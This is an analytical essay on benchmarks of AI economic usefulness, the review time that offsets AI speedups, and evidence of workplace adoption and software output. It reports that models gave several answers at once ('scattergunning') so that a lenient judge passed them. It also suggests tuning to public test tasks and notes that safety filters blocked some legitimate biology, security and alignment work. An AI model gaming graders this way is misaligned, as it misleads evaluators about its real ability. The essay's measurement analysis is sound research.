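The kind of work explains much of the gap. The developers chose projects whose results an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so the index has a high share of 3D modelling, animation, audio and design, where AI models are weak. One client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have rendered the picture from was untextured and malformed, and no client who opened the file would have paid for it.

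Scores have still risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Import AI (2026) dates the rise from October 2025 to July 2026 and gives 16.1%. The Decoder explains that this earlier figure covers only the 218 projects the evaluators had finished when the US government restricted access to the model.

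Some of the increase came from changes to the tests rather than from better models. In the first round, each model had an hour per project. In the newer round, models had 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticise their work before submission. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Earlier models might have done better with the same help.

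On the index, models succeed at long projects about as often as at short ones, or slightly more often, so a time horizon can't summarise their ability. This complicates Schrittwieser's larger argument. Current models can finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's exponential may describe software well even if no similar trend exists for work like this.

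### Cluttered files and specialist problems

Unlike GDPval, APEX-Agents tests whether a model can find the right information. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks for AI developers, has them build simulated workplaces with an average of over 160 files, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. Many of the files are irrelevant to the task. A model might have to calculate what shareholders would gain if a company became a property trust, using documents stored among those of unrelated clients. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of required facts.

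*APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in January, when the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash later reached 49.6% on the original version, according to Mercor's *Model releases*. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, and a later copy of its *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

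These last two numbers can't be compared with the first two. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, describe a revised test with 80 tasks per field instead of 160, clearer instructions and a new judge. They had found that models were "scattergunning", giving several answers to a question that had one, and that the old judge passed any response that included the right answer. The new judge gives such responses zero, but the clearer tasks raised scores overall. The rise from 30% to 75.5% therefore reflects both better models and a different test, and only the rise from 24.0% to 49.6% is a reasonably clean measure of improvement in the models.

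Bennett and colleagues also found a weakness that GDPval could not have detected. GPT-5.6 Sol looked through the simulated e-mails and messages in only about 15% of its runs, although it was told they might contain useful information. It scored markedly better when it did. The models were also inconsistent. Even GPT-6 Astra, the steadiest, solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, is harder still. It has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, materials science and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that a benchmark which selects occupations by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, misses the work for which the strongest models are worth their price. The best model scored 12% at launch. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model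 Releases on GDPx*, reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Safety filters that block some work in biology, cybersecurity and alignment lowered both scores.

A low score on a test like this doesn't mean a model is equally far below a working professional. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail, and at launch nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Mercor used AI models to make its original APEX-Agents tasks harder, and nobody knows how much less like ordinary work this made them.

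Mercor also has a commercial interest. Its paper, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, advertises more than 50,000 tasks for licence as ready-made datasets, and a test that exposes a weakness helps to sell the training data that might fix it. This interest matters when reading Mercor's results on GDPval, which it extended with new tasks of its own. Five recent models scored between 79% and 86% on OpenAI's public tasks, but between 58% and 65% on the extended version. Developers may have trained on material close to the public tasks, as Schrittwieser worried had happened with older benchmarks, or Mercor may have written harder tasks. The gap varies from 13 points for Fable 5 to 27 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Difficulty alone would probably have affected the models more evenly, so some tuning to the public tasks seems likely.

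### Barak's messiness tax

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replies to this whole line of criticism on his blog, Windows on Theory. He is sure that a "messiness tax" applies when models move from benchmarks to real work, but he suspects that it lowers their level of performance without changing how fast they improve, which he calls an open question. If the tax cuts every time horizon to a fixed fraction *c*, performance on messy work lags behind performance on clean work by a constant *d* × log₂(1/*c*), where *d* is the doubling time. At METR's newer doubling time of 129 days, a tenfold cut means a lag of about 14 months.

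At first sight, the scores fit his view fairly well, because the low scores on other tests were catching up with those on GDPval. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about fourfold between February and the summer of 2026. On the original APEX-Agents, they tripled in roughly half a year. On GDPval, they slightly more than doubled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

But much of this evidence doesn't bear on messiness. The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, supplies only the information a project needs, so its low scores come from the kind of work and the length of the projects. Longer time limits and bigger budgets also helped raise its scores. And a tax on task length makes no difference to the forecast where length doesn't predict success. APEX-Agents is the better test of Barak's idea, but its comparable scores cover only a few months.

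Repeating OpenAI's experiment with shortened prompts on each new model would be more conclusive than any of these comparisons, because it keeps the task the same and changes only how much the model is told. If Barak is right, newer models should eventually do as well on the short prompts as an older model did on the full ones, and the time this takes should stay about the same from one generation to the next.

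## Evidence from workplaces: review time, use and output

Schrittwieser expected better models to make 2026 a pivotal year for integrating AI into the economy. But checking a model's work uses up some of the time it saves, and OpenAI's researchers estimated this loss in an appendix to *GDPval*.

### What checking costs

The figure that reached the news ignored checking. Axios reported that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but added that this counted only the models' running time and the price of using them. The researchers also considered a more realistic routine, in which a professional gives the task to a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

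*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's running time, *R* the time a professional needs to review the result, *H* the time the professional would need to do the task alone, and *w* the chance that the result passes. The researchers defined *w* as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's. But they used 39.0% for GPT-5, which is almost exactly its wins-plus-ties rate, so they seem to have counted ties as passes.

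On average, the professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, so it ran for about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, and the 90-fold speedup shrinks to 1.12-fold. OpenAI's researchers did the same for three older models, and also for a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one passes:

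| Model | Score used | Speedup, running time only | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o has the largest speedup by running time, yet using it would have slowed the professionals down. A model saves time only if *w* exceeds (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is about 28% for GPT-5's times. GPT-5 was not far above that threshold, so in 2025 a model could score near expert level on GDPval and still save very little time.

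Later models are well above it. To illustrate, the next table keeps GPT-5's running and review times and changes only the score or the human time. The 84.9% is GPT-5.5's score from April 2026.

| Assumption | Working alone | Using the model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% of results pass | 404 min | 360 min | 1.12× |
| 84.9% pass | 404 min | 174 min | 2.3× |
| All pass | 404 min | 113 min | 3.6× |
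| 39% pass, human time halved | 202 min | 237 min | 0.85× |
| 84.9% pass, human time halved | 202 min | 144 min | 1.4× |

Even a perfect model could speed up the work by at most 3.6-fold in this calculation, because a person still spends 109 minutes reviewing the output. The speedup depends almost as much on how long professionals take to do the tasks as on the model's score, and that time is uncertain. Professionals reported their own times, which reviewers then checked. *GDPval* uses an average of 404 minutes in this calculation but elsewhere gives a mean of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks. Using the longer time would raise GPT-5's speedup to 1.24-fold.

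The formula probably understates the time saved. The 109 minutes come from graders who were seeing a task for the first time, whereas professionals who hand over their own task already know it. Professionals would also often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's requests are unusually complete.

### How bad the rejected work was

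The formula also counts a slightly weaker report as a complete failure. To find out how serious GPT-5's failures were, OpenAI's researchers asked other experts to rate deliverables that had lost to the human's. The experts called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and preferred the model's version in another 23%. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

A client who only needs adequate work could therefore use much more of GPT-5's output than its score suggests. If professionals accepted everything that these experts found at least acceptable, they would accept about 82% of its deliverables, and the formula would give a 2.2-fold speedup.

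About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. That is about 1.8% of all its deliverables, or one in 55. The formula leaves out the cost of such errors, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimate that a task costs $361 in professional time without AI and about $307 with GPT-5, a saving of $54. If reviewers missed one catastrophic error in ten, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the saving. The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that professionals make.

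### Experts who used AI on the same tasks

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measured directly how much time AI saves on the 220 public GDPval tasks. It compared experts who worked alone with experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 in a chat window. Counting the time spent writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting, the experts with AI took about 23% less time, a 1.3-fold speedup. Their work also seems to have been better, because GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched or beat it only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided experts' work.

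Different people worked with and without AI, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people. An AI judge compared the quality of the work, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases that both assessed.

The study's figures also suggest that OpenAI's human times may be too long. GLM 5.2 saved an average of 1.64 expert hours per task, counting its failures as zero. It equalled or beat the unaided experts on about 58% of tasks when weighted in the same way, so the experts must have needed a little over three hours on average for those tasks. OpenAI's average for all tasks was nearly seven hours. Some of that difference is expected, because models do best on short tasks. With three hours and ten minutes of human time and Opus 4.7's GDPval score of 80.3%, the formula predicts a speedup of about 1.3-fold, which matches the measured speedup. The match may be luck, because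 the review time still comes from OpenAI's graders.

These experts were completing test tasks rather than serving clients, and field evidence is scarcer for GDPval's occupations outside software. MIT Sloan mentions studies of accountants and manufacturing firms that found productivity gains. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool for e-mail, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on e-mail, but there was little sign that they took on more or different tasks.

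### Do GDPval gains predict use?

If GDPval measures something that matters at work, people should adopt a new model fastest in the jobs where its score improved most. Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar tested this in OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), using data from companies that pay for ChatGPT. For 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and administration, they compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in the share of requests that went to OpenAI's frontier models.

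Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between departments' GDPval gains and their growth. Differences in GDPval gains therefore account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.69. Schrittwieser would expect a positive correlation, but chance could easily have produced this one. Errors in measuring each department's GDPval gain would weaken the correlation, so the true link may be stronger.

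Use grew substantially across all departments, and a comparison between departments can't explain that shared growth. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Most of the increase therefore came from existing ChatGPT users sending more of their work to its strongest models. The data cover only OpenAI's paying business customers and count requests rather than finished work, so someone who asks four times to get a usable spreadsheet adds more to this measure than someone who succeeds at once.

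### Longer tasks from a minority of users

Johnston and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied how much work people give Codex at a time. Codex is the company's agent for programming and other computer work, and it can open files, run programs and change documents by itself. In December 2025, 2.1% of its individual users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. So by the date of Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast, many people were at least giving models a day's work.

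These figures are based on what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded. A model estimated how long the work would take a person, using a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Users were counted if they made at least one long request in a month.

Over four weeks in May and June, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active users with individual accounts and 17.3% of those with business accounts used Codex. Use outside programming was growing faster, but from a low base. For the average legal worker at an outside company, Codex produced 1.9% of the text generated by Codex and ChatGPT together. At OpenAI, that share was above 90% in almost every department.

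### More code, but far fewer extra releases

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

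They measured output at several stages. Developers save small batches of changes as "commits", submit larger ones to colleagues for approval as "pull requests", and eventually publish a version for users as a "release". The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with 1 before |
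|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers thus made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple case illustrates how strong that constraint is. Suppose that a stage combines code and human effort with equal weight. At this elasticity, its output is

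*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*E*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *C* is the amount of code and *E* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over part of their stage.

More new apps appeared on Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

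*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such workplace. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covered 802 developers and found that the company reached the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

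The company handled the extra volume by changing how it reviewed code. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved work without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat. That is good evidence that quality didn't collapse, though some faults take longer to surface. By reducing human review time, the company raised the limit on the speedup in OpenAI's formula but left more errors for software to catch.

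The company placed no limits on the use of AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable case, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. They also couldn't separate the effects of three successive Claude models, because the records don't show which model a developer used. Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed major model launches. Better models therefore probably contributed, along with practice, but neither study shows how much.

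### Does organisational change set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how fast AI affects society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. On their view, Schrittwieser could be right about the benchmarks and still expect businesses to change sooner than they will.

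Johnston and colleagues support a similar view with the history of electric power. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came when factories used many small motors and rearranged the floor around them, a change that took decades to spread. An office that uses AI to draft the same reports for the same chain of approvals resembles the early electric factory.

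Their best evidence is that people with access to the same tools use them differently. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75%, while the company was running training sessions and encouraging every department to adopt it. But OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and can use them without limits, so other firms may not be able to adopt them as quickly. The tools also improved in those months, so training can't explain the whole increase. The example still suggests that AI could spread faster than electric motors did, since an office can try a new workflow without rebuilding anything.

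The objection to judging the models by workplace data is that the data arrive late. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's researchers call adoption and productivity figures "lagging indicators" and offer the benchmark as a way to anticipate effects. The software studies do lag. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Demirer and colleagues published in May, so neither study could measure how the following autumn's models affected output. Companies also need time to raise their output. A firm in another field that started when GPT-5.2 passed parity in December 2025, and took as long as the software company, would not have doubled its output until October 2026.

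However, Schrittwieser may still have been right about the year if firms reorganised in 2026 and researchers haven't yet published the results, whereas he was too early if firms are only now starting, no matter how good the models were. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (December 2025) described businesses as only beginning to turn AI's capabilities into large-scale uses. Six months later, 17.3% of business users had tried Codex in a four-week period. That fits slow adoption better than a change that researchers had missed, at least for agents that do whole tasks.
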